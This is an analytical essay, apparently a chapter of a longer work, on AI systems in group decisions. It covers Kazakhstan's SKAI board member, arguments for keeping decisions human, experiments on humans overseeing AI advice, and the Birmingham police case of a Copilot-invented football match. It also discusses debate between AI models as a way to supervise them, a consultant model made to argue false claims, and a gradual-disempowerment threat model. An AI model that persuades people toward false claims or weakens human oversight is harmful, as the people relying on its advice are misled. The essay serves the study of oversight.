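One AI system has been given the title of a member as well as the work. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, presented SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the country's president in October 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) described it as a "digital independent member" of the board with voting rights, and also as a new "tool" for improving corporate governance. SKAI analyses regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and other documents the fund has accumulated. It uses a Kazakh language model and runs in a closed system on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio.

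Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as one of eight members, with a starting date of 26 September 2025. The prime minister chairs the board. The fund counts four of the eight as independent directors, but SKAI isn't one of them, despite the announcement.

The legal force of SKAI's vote is uncertain. A railway company that the fund owns has prepared a draft document for a Hong Kong stock market listing. According to its section *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, the government, as the fund's sole shareholder, appointed SKAI to the board "as an additional member on a pilot basis". That could mean a full director on top of the usual number, or a trial participant whose vote the secretary records but doesn't count.

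On its board page, the fund cites Kazakhstan's Law on Joint-Stock Companies for the criteria that directors must meet, but it doesn't explain how software meets them or what would happen if SKAI's vote decided a motion. Some company laws, such as Delaware's, require every director to be a human being. If Kazakh law has a similar rule with no exception for the fund, SKAI's vote has no legal force, and anyone challenging a resolution that passed by that one vote would have a strong case. Until a court or the government clarifies this, the claim that SKAI has "voting rights" rests on the fund's own description.

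If every director votes, all votes count equally and a motion needs a majority, even a fully valid vote by SKAI would seldom be decisive. With seven people on the board, SKAI could turn a 4 to 3 majority into a 4 to 4 tie. It could carry a motion supported by three of them only if the chair were one of the three and had a casting vote. The Hong Kong draft lists only six people besides SKAI, and on a board of that size SKAI could break a 3 to 3 tie.

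SKAI's independence is also doubtful. The government can remove board members early, and a system that relies heavily on the board's past decisions may repeat the board's mistakes. SKAI also runs on Kazakhtelecom's computer. Under the fund's rules, a member with a conflict of interest doesn't vote on the matter, so a human director whose livelihood depended on Kazakhtelecom would presumably have to stand aside when the board discussed that company.

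SKAI is an easier case for Storrs-Fox's argument than the procurement agent is. Several people can object to any motion before the board votes, so they can use their moral grasp to influence what the fund does. The human directors also formed a working board before SKAI joined, and would do so again if the pilot ended, so the comparison with left-handed employees doesn't apply. The procurement agent has no title and no vote, but it can commit its company when nobody is able to object.

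It isn't clear that SKAI has much influence on the fund's attitudes either. Samruk-Kazyna reports that its board met 21 times in 2025 and considered 79 matters, but its board page doesn't show how SKAI voted on any of them. If the fund published SKAI's votes and reasons alongside the human directors' votes, outsiders could see whether SKAI has ever disagreed with the majority and whether anyone changed their mind as a result.

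## The case for keeping some decisions wholly human

If the fund published SKAI's votes and they turned out to be better than the human members' votes, then on accuracy alone SKAI should have more influence. Some philosophers and lawyers argue that for certain decisions, such as whether a court should punish someone or a government should start a war, even a large gain in accuracy doesn't justify giving AI a larger role.

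There are four main arguments for keeping some decisions wholly human: people subject to power need reasons they can contest, members of a democratic body have a claim to an equal say, some judgments call for someone who understands how they affect others, and institutions that no longer need people may stop serving them. All four assume that a decision can be correct and still be made in the wrong way. A simpler argument is that accuracy can't settle everything, because a recommendation to act contains a value judgment as well as a prediction.

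### The value judgment in a yes or no

Suppose the licensing panel's AI system estimates a 12% risk that a clinic is unsafe. Whether the panel should refuse depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Let L be the harm of licensing an unsafe clinic, R the harm of refusing a safe one, and p the risk that the clinic is unsafe. Licensing then has an expected harm of pL, and refusing has an expected harm of (1 − p)R. Refusing does less expected harm when

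p > R / (L + R).

If a wrong licence is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold is one in ten, and the panel should refuse at 12%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is one in five, and the panel should license the clinic. The system's estimate is the same in both cases, and a better estimate would not show how much worse a wrong licence is. A system that outputs "refuse" at 12% has in effect treated a wrong licence as more than 7.3 times as bad as a wrong refusal, whether or not anyone chose that figure.

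The voting weights that make a group most likely to be right treat wrongly approving and wrongly refusing as equally bad. With those weights, the panel would license any clinic with a risk below 50%. Few people would want this, and institutions often deliberately treat one mistake as worse than the other. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) gives the example of a bank that uses a scoring system meant to avoid bad loans and accepts that it will turn away some people who would have repaid.

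### Reasons that people can contest

Danaher's 2016 paper *The Threat of Algocracy* gives the best-known version of the argument from reasons. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part. The term can cover a tax office whose software picks people to audit, even if an official signs the letters.

Danaher worries that growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy public bodies need to exercise authority over people rightfully. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without drawing on the political philosophy behind it. Danaher does draw on it, and he thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. Accurate evidence doesn't excuse cruelty to a witness, and respectful treatment doesn't excuse a plainly harmful outcome. He argues that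 a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and that reliance on algorithms limits both.

Danaher models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's argument about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. People may reject the authority of a group whose reasons they can't follow, even if that group finds the right answer more often than everyone else. Danaher thinks algorithms are likely to be harder to follow than experts, because companies and agencies keep them secret, programmers often can't say why a machine-learning system produced a given output, and each new system runs on top of older ones. He thinks a taxpayer must be able to scrutinise the factors the software uses, and not just know that it tends to find tax evaders, though she doesn't need to master the code.

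Better explanations solve only part of this problem. A counterfactual explanation would tell the owner of a rejected clinic what change, such as a stronger roof, would have led to a different result. That would help her reapply, but not argue that the standard for roofs is too strict. Publishing the model helps mainly people who can understand it. *Beyond transparency* argues that both approaches promise to empower people but leave them dependent, and that explanations should instead help the public scrutinise an algorithm's power and establish who is responsible for it.

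Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties towards them, and that an algorithm doesn't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. But the licensing panel does have them, and buying software doesn't remove them. The objection is therefore stronger against Danaher's account of why rule by algorithm would be illegitimate than against a duty on the panel to explain itself.

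How far that duty limits AI depends on whether the owner has a right to know what caused the refusal or a right to a justification she can dispute. A panel that relied on an opaque system can't tell her the cause. It can still justify the refusal by saying that the roof fails the load standard and giving her the engineer's calculation, even if an AI system first drew attention to the roof. Requiring a justification fits appeals better, since a court mostly examines whether the grounds are sound. This requirement permits AI advice but excludes a refusal that the members can defend only by citing the system's score.

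Danaher doubts that human review is enough to keep these systems legitimate. Reviewers can't check a system they can't interpret, and if only specialists can interpret it, citizens have to defer to the specialists. He doesn't conclude that governments should dismantle the systems, because he thinks they can improve results and perhaps fairness.

### An equal say

In a referendum, each citizen has one vote, although some know far more than others. A rule that weighted votes by accuracy might produce better policies, but most supporters of democracy would reject it because they think people who must live under the same laws should have an equal say in making them. Giving an AI system a vote at a town meeting would reduce every resident's share of the decision and give whoever trained the system a kind of influence that no resident has.

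The political philosopher Cristina Lafont criticises "shortcuts" that bypass citizens in public decisions. *Democratic self-government and the algocratic shortcut* extends her criticism to algorithms in fields such as welfare and criminal justice. When officials assume that an algorithm is neutral and let it decide, citizens lose a chance to deliberate about the decision and demand a justification. Equal votes may also help the losing side accept a decision, since they know their votes counted as much as anyone's.

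The argument is strong for a legislature but weak for the licensing panel. Nobody has a democratic right to a one-fifth share in decisions about clinics. Parliament gave five people this power because it expected them to use it well, and it could have chosen three people or a single engineer instead. If elected representatives openly authorise an AI system and can withdraw it, citizens have as much say over the system as they have over the panel.

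Supporters of Lafont can reply that a legislature that delegates enough decisions has little left to decide. But many democracies let independent central banks set interest rates, so the objection must be to how much is delegated, or to delegation that citizens can't reverse. It doesn't show that any particular technical decision has to stay with people.

### Grasping what a decision does to someone

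Suppose a judge sentences a man to life in prison, and an unbiased AI system would have given him the same sentence. Susienka thinks the man would still have lost something if the system had decided, because he has a claim to recognition respect, which people deserve simply as moral agents. To give him this respect, someone must "bear the moral weight" of the sentence by endorsing it for him in particular and facing what it will do to his life. A clerk who reads out a system's result doesn't bear that weight. Storrs-Fox's condition about moral grasp concerns who is to blame for a wrong, whereas Susienka's argument applies even when nobody has done anything wrong.

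Susienka also thinks that judges and citizens who hand over such decisions may lose the ability to assess whether a law is good, and the sense that they are responsible for their society's laws. A judge who must apply a harsh law themselves has to keep asking whether it is a good one.

Part of her case is that a statistical system judges people like the defendant, not the defendant himself. This distinguishes it from a human judge less than it seems to, because a judge who expects a first offender with a steady job to stay out of trouble is generalising too. The judge can listen to the defendant's reasons for not fitting the pattern, but a language model with a transcript of the hearing could also take account of some of them. The argument for a human judge is stronger when it concerns what a sentence means. A sentence condemns a person as well as confining him, and it is doubtful that a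 system can condemn anyone. This argument doesn't apply to choosing which patient gets the next available scan, because that choice condemns no one.

A harder objection concerns the defendant's own interests. Suppose judges wrongly imprison five people in every hundred, and an AI system would wrongly imprison two. Recognition is little comfort to the three additional people whom the judges imprison. Susienka claims only that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should debate which ones. If the right belongs to the defendant, he could perhaps waive it and accept the machine's verdict. Her concern for judges and citizens is a reason not to let him, but it depends on a prediction about how people will change, and he would have to bear a risk for everyone else's benefit.

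### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and economies serve people partly because they depend on them. Voters and customers influence institutions deliberately, but governments also need people for taxes, labour and military service, so they have reason to educate their citizens and keep their cooperation. Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

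If AI systems produced most of the wealth and staffed the ministries and police, elections might continue while governments lost many of their other reasons to care what people want. Officials and companies could bring this about just by continuing to choose the cheaper and more capable option, even if no AI system malfunctioned or sought power. Those who refused would lose out to competitors. More accurate AI makes this worse by giving everyone a stronger reason to replace people.

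The law professor Michael Livermore makes a related argument about officials in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025). Civil servants who object to orders, judges who block them and administrators who demand justifications make government less efficient, but they also slow a government that wants to abuse its power. An algorithm would carry out its instructions. Livermore doesn't think a person in the loop is enough, since isolated workers who click "approve" all day won't resist anything. He accepts that context matters, and thinks Albania's announced plan to have an AI avatar choose suppliers for all public contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year, may be defensible because of the country's problem with corruption.

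Officials don't always use their discretion to protect people. In the American South, registrars used it for decades to keep Black citizens off the electoral roll. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection. Accounts like the one by Kulveit and colleagues, Jedlička argues, show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, and they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that might correct them, such as protest movements. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate resistance, but they expect companies that profit from AI to use their wealth to weaken it. We can't settle the dispute by looking at history, because every state so far has depended on its people.

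*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who has authority. They become permanently disempowered only if they lose that influence with no realistic way to regain it. Letting a system renew clinic licences falls far short of that. The danger comes from thousands of such choices, each reasonable, so the panel can't use this argument to choose which decisions to keep for itself. The argument better supports limits on whole institutions, such as a rule that a ministry must keep enough trained staff to run without its AI systems.

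### The decision to go to war

All four arguments apply when a state decides whether to use force. Erskine and Miller argued in *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024) that AI would inevitably enter such decisions, probably soon, because it was spreading through other kinds of decision-making and states would want to match their adversaries. Their subject is the choice to start a war, not a drone's choice of target during one. Researchers in their project have since written policy recommendations for Australia's Department of Defence, published in the Australian National University's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025). In *Computer says, "war"* (2026), Erskine and Miller treat AI-informed decisions to start wars as a change that policymakers must prepare for and direct.

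An AI system might estimate for a cabinet that there is a 70% chance a neighbouring country will attack within two days. If a strike now would prevent the attack, then by the same reasoning as for the clinic, striking at 70% makes sense only if a needless strike is less than about 2.3 times as bad as failing to stop a real attack. Both would kill people, and ministers might reasonably refuse to put a number on either. International law also restricts when a state may use force, regardless of this calculation.

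The 70% figure would be hard to trust. The panel can test its adviser on many old buildings, but wars are rare and each crisis is different, so nobody can check whether attacks follow 70% of such warnings. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, which the system did not take into account.

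Parliaments and inquiries need reasons they can examine. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, British inquiries questioned ministers and intelligence officials about their claims that Iraq had banned weapons. If the case for war had rested on an AI estimate, an inquiry could have asked these ministers and officials why they trusted it, but might never have learned how the AI reached it. Elected members can also stop their country from going to war, as in August 2013, when the House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 against military action in Syria and the government complied.

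Ministers who order a war should grasp that they are ordering people to kill and die. An AI recommendation may weaken that sense of responsibility if ministers think the system has already weighed the need for restraint. Soldiers can also restrain governments by refusing to fight, and Kulveit and colleagues note that automated forces would weaken this check.

There is still a good case for AI advice when deciding whether to go to war, because human groups have made terrible mistakes in these decisions. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories relied heavily on one informant, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. A system that traced every claim in a briefing back to its source could have shown ministers how thin the evidence was.

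It is harder to keep a decision human when there is little time to make it. A missile may leave only minutes to respond, and a cyberattack may leave less. A government can authorise a system in advance to shoot down incoming missiles without also letting it decide to retaliate. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that human beings, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement doesn't prevent either side from using AI to warn and advise the people who decide.

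### Human faults, lost benefits and rules set in advance

Critics of this view point out that human groups are opaque too. English juries don't give reasons for their verdicts, and the discursive dilemma can lead the licensing panel to refuse a licence when no single ground for refusal has majority support. People may also be unaware of their own prejudices. According to Danaher, the legal scholar Tal Zarsky suggests that automation can protect minorities by limiting human discretion, and that privileged people may prefer human officials because they expect to benefit from the officials' bias.

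Danaher doesn't endorse this, because designers can build bias into an algorithm. Susienka describes how COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending, wrongly rated Black people as high risk more often than white people. The critics' point still applies to anyone who compares a flawed system with an ideal committee. A body that rejects AI because the system can't give reasons should also require its members to give theirs.

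Refusing to use a better tool also harms people. Suppose the panel wrongly licenses eight unsafe clinics a year, and an AI system would license only three without rejecting any more safe ones. Keeping the decision human would expose the patients of five more clinics to danger each year, and nobody asked those patients whether legitimacy was worth the risk. Chomanski, replying to Danaher in 2022, stresses that governments can have good reasons to use algorithmic decision support. Keeping the decision human may be worth the extra errors in a criminal trial, but they are hard to justify when the decision is whether a roof is safe.

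The value judgment in a recommendation doesn't always require a new human decision either. Suppose the five members agree on each clinic's risk but think a wrong licence is 2, 4, 5, 9 and 12 times as bad as a wrong refusal. They would then refuse a licence when the risk exceeds about 33%, 20%, 17%, 10% and 8% respectively. At a risk of 12%, three would license the clinic and two would refuse. In every case, the majority would side with the member whose ratio is 5. The panel could therefore adopt that ratio in advance, and software that applied it would reach the same results as a vote.

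This works only while one ratio fits every application. Refusing the only clinic within 50 kilometres does more harm than refusing the fifth on the same street. The members could write a rule for remote clinics too, but eventually an application will involve a harm they hadn't thought of, such as a shortage of beds during an epidemic. Someone then has to notice that the rule no longer reflects the panel's priorities and have the power to set it aside.

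### Advice, votes or verdicts?

Taken literally, a "wholly human" decision would exclude AI advice and AI votes as well as AI verdicts. The arguments seldom support a ban that broad. They are strongest against AI verdicts that no person can reject, particularly in criminal trials and decisions to go to war.

Giving an AI system a counted vote is harder to judge. In a legislature, it conflicts with members' equal say. On a court, it could send someone to prison even though most of the human judges voted to acquit. If two of five judges vote to convict and an AI system with two votes sides with them, the defendant is convicted by 4 to 3. A counted vote is much less troubling on a panel deciding whether a beam will hold, provided that the panel has chosen the safety standard and can show the owner the calculation.

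Most of the arguments for keeping decisions human still allow AI to give advice, as long as the people deciding understand and accept their reasons for acting. But Susienka doubts that people who can override a system would often do so, given the pressure to conform. To reduce that pressure, a court could have the judge settle on a sentence before she sees the system's figure, and then explain any large difference.

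A group can also limit what the advice contains. The panel's system could report a 12% risk and the evidence for it without recommending a refusal, so that the members have to rank the harms themselves. They would still have to notice if the estimate was wrong and the true risk was, say, 30%.

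## Can groups tell good AI advice from bad?

If the licensing panel's AI system estimates a 12% risk when the true risk is 30%, leaving the decision to people protects patients only if somebody notices the mistake. Supporters of the adviser view assume that members catch such mistakes often enough. Supporters of counting AI judgments worry instead that members reject correct advice.

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, which can lead a group member to act on a bad recommendation, or to overlook a cracked beam because the system didn't flag it. But a member who checks the advice thoroughly can still over-rely on it if she lacks the training to see what is wrong with it.

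### When having the last word helps

Suppose the system answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 80 buildings out of 100, and the panel can reject any recommendation. Each rejection reverses the answer, so the panel will get more than 80 right only if it rejects more wrong recommendations than right ones.

| What the panel does | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Right advice rejected (of 80) | Correct decisions |
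|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects a quarter of all advice | 5 | 20 | 65 |
| Rejects half the wrong advice and a quarter of the right | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Rejects half the wrong advice and a tenth of the right | 10 | 8 | 82 |

A panel that rejects right and wrong advice at the same rate does worse than one that accepts everything. Even the panel in the third row, which rejects wrong advice at twice the rate of right advice, loses ten correct decisions, because far more of the advice is right than wrong.

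In general, let a be the probability that the system is right, w the share of wrong recommendations that the group rejects, and c the share of correct ones that it rejects. The group's accuracy is a(1 − c) + (1 − a)w, which is higher than the system's own accuracy only if

w / c > a / (1 − a).

If an AI system is right 80% of the time, a group that sometimes overrides it will be more accurate than the system alone only if it rejects wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which it rejects right advice. That ratio rises to nine for a system that is right 90% of the time, and to nineteen at 95%. It is therefore harder for people to improve accuracy by overriding a better system.

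This comparison is with the AI system alone. The panel in the third row loses much of the AI system's accuracy, but it is still right slightly more often than five independent members without AI, who reach 68.3% when each is right 60% of the time.

The required ratio also changes when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose the system is right in 90% of the cases where it recommends a licence, and licensing an unsafe clinic is nine times as bad as refusing a safe one. The members then reduce expected harm if they are even slightly more likely to reject a bad recommendation to license than a good one. It can therefore be worth leaving the final decision to them, even though they will be wrong more often than if they always followed the system.

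### People who decide alone with AI advice

Most experiments on AI advice study individuals. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people were more accurate than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was more accurate. That fits the formula, because people with a more accurate adviser have fewer mistakes to catch and more correct advice that they could wrongly reject.

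"Whichever was better" is a demanding standard, because an organisation often doesn't know in advance whether the person or the machine will do better. The experiments also predate most of today's language models, but they are still evidence against assuming that a person and a machine will correct each other's errors. Losses appeared mainly in tasks where people had to decide something, as the panel does. Results were better when people used AI to create content.

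People can also rely too little on AI advice. In the data behind the hybrid confirmation tree, they mostly rejected correct advice that contradicted their first answer.

Volunteers in experiments have little at stake, so a randomised trial with working judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, is especially valuable. After an arrest, software used the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they would miss a court date or commit another crime. In randomly chosen cases, the judge saw the score before deciding on bail. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,891 cases in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* and found that seeing the score changed judges' decisions little overall.

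A further analysis suggests that this was not under-reliance, because the judges who ignored the recommendations were not, on the whole, rejecting better decisions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of judges' decisions to impose cash bail. Simply following the recommendations would generally have produced worse decisions than the judges made, whether or not they saw the score. However, the tool was a simple points system, and each judge decided alone.

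Warning people about an adviser's faults might help them see which advice to reject. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or deny parole to fictional prisoners. Each participant decided some cases unaided, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation plus a chart showing how ethnically biased the AI might be. The researchers gave the same criminal histories to Black and white, male and female prisoners, so differences in their records couldn't explain differences in treatment.

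Participants were less biased by sex and ethnicity with the chart than when they decided unaided. The chart improved fairness only marginally over the plain recommendations, which the researchers had balanced. It came from a random number generator, so participants couldn't use it to identify wrong recommendations. It may have made them fairer by prompting them to think about bias, which is useful but different from learning to spot bad advice. Explanations can even make people less critical. Daish and colleagues describe earlier work by Bansal and colleagues in which people accepted AI advice more readily when it came with an explanation, but were no more accurate.

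### Persuasive advisers and opposing arguments

A language model can also argue for its recommendation, and it may do so better than the people it advises. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, report that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Neither result concerns a committee that can confer before it decides. But if an AI system is this persuasive, a panel member who finds its case for a licence convincing has learned little about whether the building is safe.

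One remedy is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides. AI safety researchers proposed such debates as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 507 people, using little-known developments in science and technology. One topic was supersonic aircraft, which some participants believed had never existed. By design, about half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic and half with a true one.

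In the debate condition, participants chose between two claims, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of them over three turns, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another condition, a single AI consultant argued for one claim, which could be true or false, and answered questions. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance.

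The consultant was like an ordinary AI adviser, except that the researchers made it argue for false claims as well as true ones. An adviser that tries to be right would mislead people less often, but the result still suggests that questioning a single persuasive adviser is a poor way to tell whether it is wrong. Debate did better, but its advantage is smaller than the 16-point rise suggests, because participants in the debates started ten points below the others. They still chose the false claim more than four times in ten.

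Participants who were confident after reading the debate were right more often. Among those who judged alone and those who later held a discussion, taken together, 61.3% were right after reading the debate. Among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% were right. The panel could therefore ask members how sure they are and look again at any application that passes on the votes of unsure members, though about a quarter of the confident judgments were also wrong.

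### Does discussion help?

A group has an advantage over a lone judge because one member can see a mistake that the others miss. But members can also reassure one another that the advice is sound.

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang et al., 2023) compared how groups and individuals predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with help from an AI model. Groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. When groups overturned a wrong recommendation, they were more confident in their decision than individuals were.

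A group can be more accurate than an individual because it relies more on an adviser, even if it is no better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and an individual rejects 40% of its wrong advice and 20% of its right advice. The individual is right 72% of the time. A group that rejects 30% of the wrong advice and 15% of the right advice is right 74% of the time, although the group and the individual are both twice as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. An organisation whose committees outperform individuals therefore can't conclude from this that discussion is exposing the AI's errors.

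Carro and colleagues also tested groups. In one experiment, two to four people read a debate, answered separately, and then talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. In another, one person held the discussion with two language models, each defending one of the claims. The table shows how often people were right at each stage.

| Who judged | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
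|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 41.3% | 57.6% | No discussion |
| People in groups of two to four | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| A person with two language models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Groups, by simple majority (calculated) | 43.1% | 62.5% | No discussion |
| Groups, by weighted vote (calculated) | 45.8% | 65.3% | No discussion |

Reading the debate helped, but the human discussion afterwards changed almost nothing. The small rise among people who talked with language models could easily be due to chance. Nobody in this experiment voted as a group. The researchers calculated what a vote would have produced from individual answers, so the last two rows show what a voting rule might achieve, not how a real committee would behave when voting. The results still give a panel some reason to collect written votes before it talks. They don't suggest that ten minutes of discussion would correct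 a misleading briefing.

The groups in the experiment consisted of strangers without expertise in the subject. Everyone had read the same debate, and few people had anything to add. The panel might do better if one of its members were a structural engineer, because the engineer could bring in knowledge that the advice lacked.

Letting a second, less capable AI system judge the debate would be cheaper, but the results were mixed. GPT-5.2 was right 84.9% of the time before reading the debates and 90.4% after. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79%, though the drop was not statistically significant, and three small open-source models also became less accurate. A panel that wants an AI judge would have to test the particular model it plans to use.

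### The football match that never took place

People in experiments usually know that they are reading AI advice, but a committee may get AI output inside an ordinary document, under the name of somebody it trusts. This happened to Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, where the council, the police and other bodies discuss the safety of events. In October 2025 the group advised that no Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters should attend their club's match at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended this, and a police report to the group cited an earlier Maccabi match against West Ham United that had never taken place.

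Cooke (2026) set out the sequence in a letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*. He was then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, and his team had watched recordings of the group's meetings.

| Date in October 2025 | What the police gave the group | What Cooke found |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | An oral briefing | The police commander's account was not materially inaccurate |
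| 10 October | A letter to the group's chair | Inaccurate and unbalanced statements about disorder in Amsterdam |
| 16 October | A second oral briefing, after which the group advised the ban | It did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies |
| 24 October | A written report for a fresh review of the decision | It repeated the letter's errors and added others, including the invented match |

The invented match was in the report of 24 October, eight days after the group advised the ban. Cooke traces the original decision to the two oral briefings and doesn't say that the match caused it. A police interviewee told Cooke's inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

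AI may still have had some influence before the ban. According to the Home Affairs Committee's parliamentary report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), some of the questionable information in the letter of 10 October also came from an AI search. Cooke thinks the commanders would have had the inaccuracies in mind when they decided on their recommendation. But he attributes their one-sided view of the fans to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. If that is right, Copilot supplied false support for a view the police were already inclined to hold.

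People made many of the errors too. The report of 24 October claimed that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed for a match in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200, and the chief constable later called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption". The report also said Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but the Dutch police knew of one Maccabi supporter who had ended up in a canal.

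Anyone could have caught the West Ham error quickly by checking a list of past fixtures. Some material in the police report had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The chief constable told MPs in December that the reference to the match came from "social media scraping", and in January that it came from a Google search. He corrected his evidence by letter after learning that an officer had used Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that he hadn't meant to mislead it but had shown a remarkable lack of curiosity.

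The advisory group was also poorly placed to object. An unusually large number of senior police attended its meetings, and Cooke concluded that they argued for the ban so forcefully that members had little choice but to accept it. But the Home Affairs Committee thought the group should have examined the police account more critically, since events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. Instead, the group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards.

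The inspectorate's final report recommends that chief constables put strong quality checks around intelligence and risk assessments made with AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). It also recommends new guidance telling members of safety advisory groups to declare any use of AI tools and to have a person verify AI-generated material in every case. With a declaration, the Birmingham group would have known which claims to check first. But requiring one would not have helped if the officer who ran the search had kept quiet about it, and it would not have revealed the errors that people made without AI. As of September 2026, the police complaints watchdog was still investigating the former chief constable and three others for gross misconduct.

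### Should oversight have to work before a body relies on it?

Many governments respond to such failures by requiring a person to review an algorithm's output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they wrongly assume people can do this job. The evidence suggests that people mostly cannot. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and apply their own biases when deciding whether to follow the algorithm.

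Green thinks such policies can do harm as well as fail to help. An official's signature reassures the public that a doubtful system is under control, so an agency can adopt a tool that it might otherwise have had to abandon. When the tool fails, the agency can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error. Green would instead require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before using it. The public could then review that case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. The EU requires overseers to have the means and competence to override a high-risk system, but it does not require a test of whether they override it at the right times.

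Nobody demanded a trial before five people could decide clinic licences, and unaided committees make serious mistakes, so Green's requirement may look like a double standard. A fair trial would account for this by comparing the new arrangement with the panel's existing performance, which would be easy to improve on if the panel were weak. The requirement rules out introducing the system first and assuming that the members will keep it safe.

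A more serious reply is that trials take time, and unsafe clinics get licences in the meantime. If an adviser could prevent five unsafe licences a year, a two-year trial that withheld it from half the applications would let through about five that it could have prevented. Vendors may also update their models several times during such a trial, so the version that passed would no longer be the version in use. An agency could limit both problems by starting with a short trial on old files and repeating it after each major update, but it would then learn less about how members behave when applicants are waiting for a decision.

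Supporters of the adviser view can also say that Green's test measures the wrong thing. They want people to decide partly so that someone can hear an applicant and answer for the result, and a panel can do this even if its overrides don't improve accuracy. This is a good reason to keep the members, but it doesn't justify telling patients that the members protect them from the system's errors without evidence that they do.

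The experiments support Green's demand for evidence better than they support a general claim that people can't oversee AI. In Dane County, following the tool automatically would generally have been worse than leaving the judges in charge. Most of the other results come from volunteers working alone on unfamiliar questions, so they show how an expert committee could fail without measuring how often one would.

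### A trial that would settle the question

The best test would use real committees deciding real cases. Researchers could recruit several licensing panels and randomly assign each application to one of three procedures. In the first, members decide without AI. In the second, they read the AI's advice before they discuss the case. In the third, each member writes down a judgment before seeing the advice. The researchers would record the AI's advice on every application, even when the panel doesn't see it, so they could also compare each procedure with the AI alone.

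Nobody finds out whether a refused clinic would have been safe. The Dane County researchers faced the same problem with people whom judges kept in jail, and random assignment helps to solve it. Suppose 1,000 applications are randomly divided, with 500 going to panels with advice and 500 to panels without. Inspectors later find that panels with advice licensed 400 clinics that proved safe, and panels without it licensed 385. Because the division was random, each set of applications should contain about the same number of safe clinics. The panels with advice must have refused about 15 fewer safe clinics, even though nobody can tell which of the refused clinics were safe. Inspectors can directly count the unsafe clinics that each set of panels licensed.

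Measuring how well members catch wrong advice takes more cases. The researchers would need about 90 wrong recommendations per procedure to tell reliably whether panels reject 50% of them under one procedure and 30% under another. If the AI is right 90% of the time, that means about 900 applications per procedure, and more if the same few panels decide them all. The researchers could collect enough wrong recommendations sooner by adding closed files with known answers and planting errors in the advice. Members would have to be told that some files were tests, but not which ones, and no licence could depend on a planted error.

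Some of the planted errors should, like the West Ham match, be false details in a colleague's report, with no label showing that they came from an AI system. Otherwise the trial would measure only how members treat advice they already know they should check.

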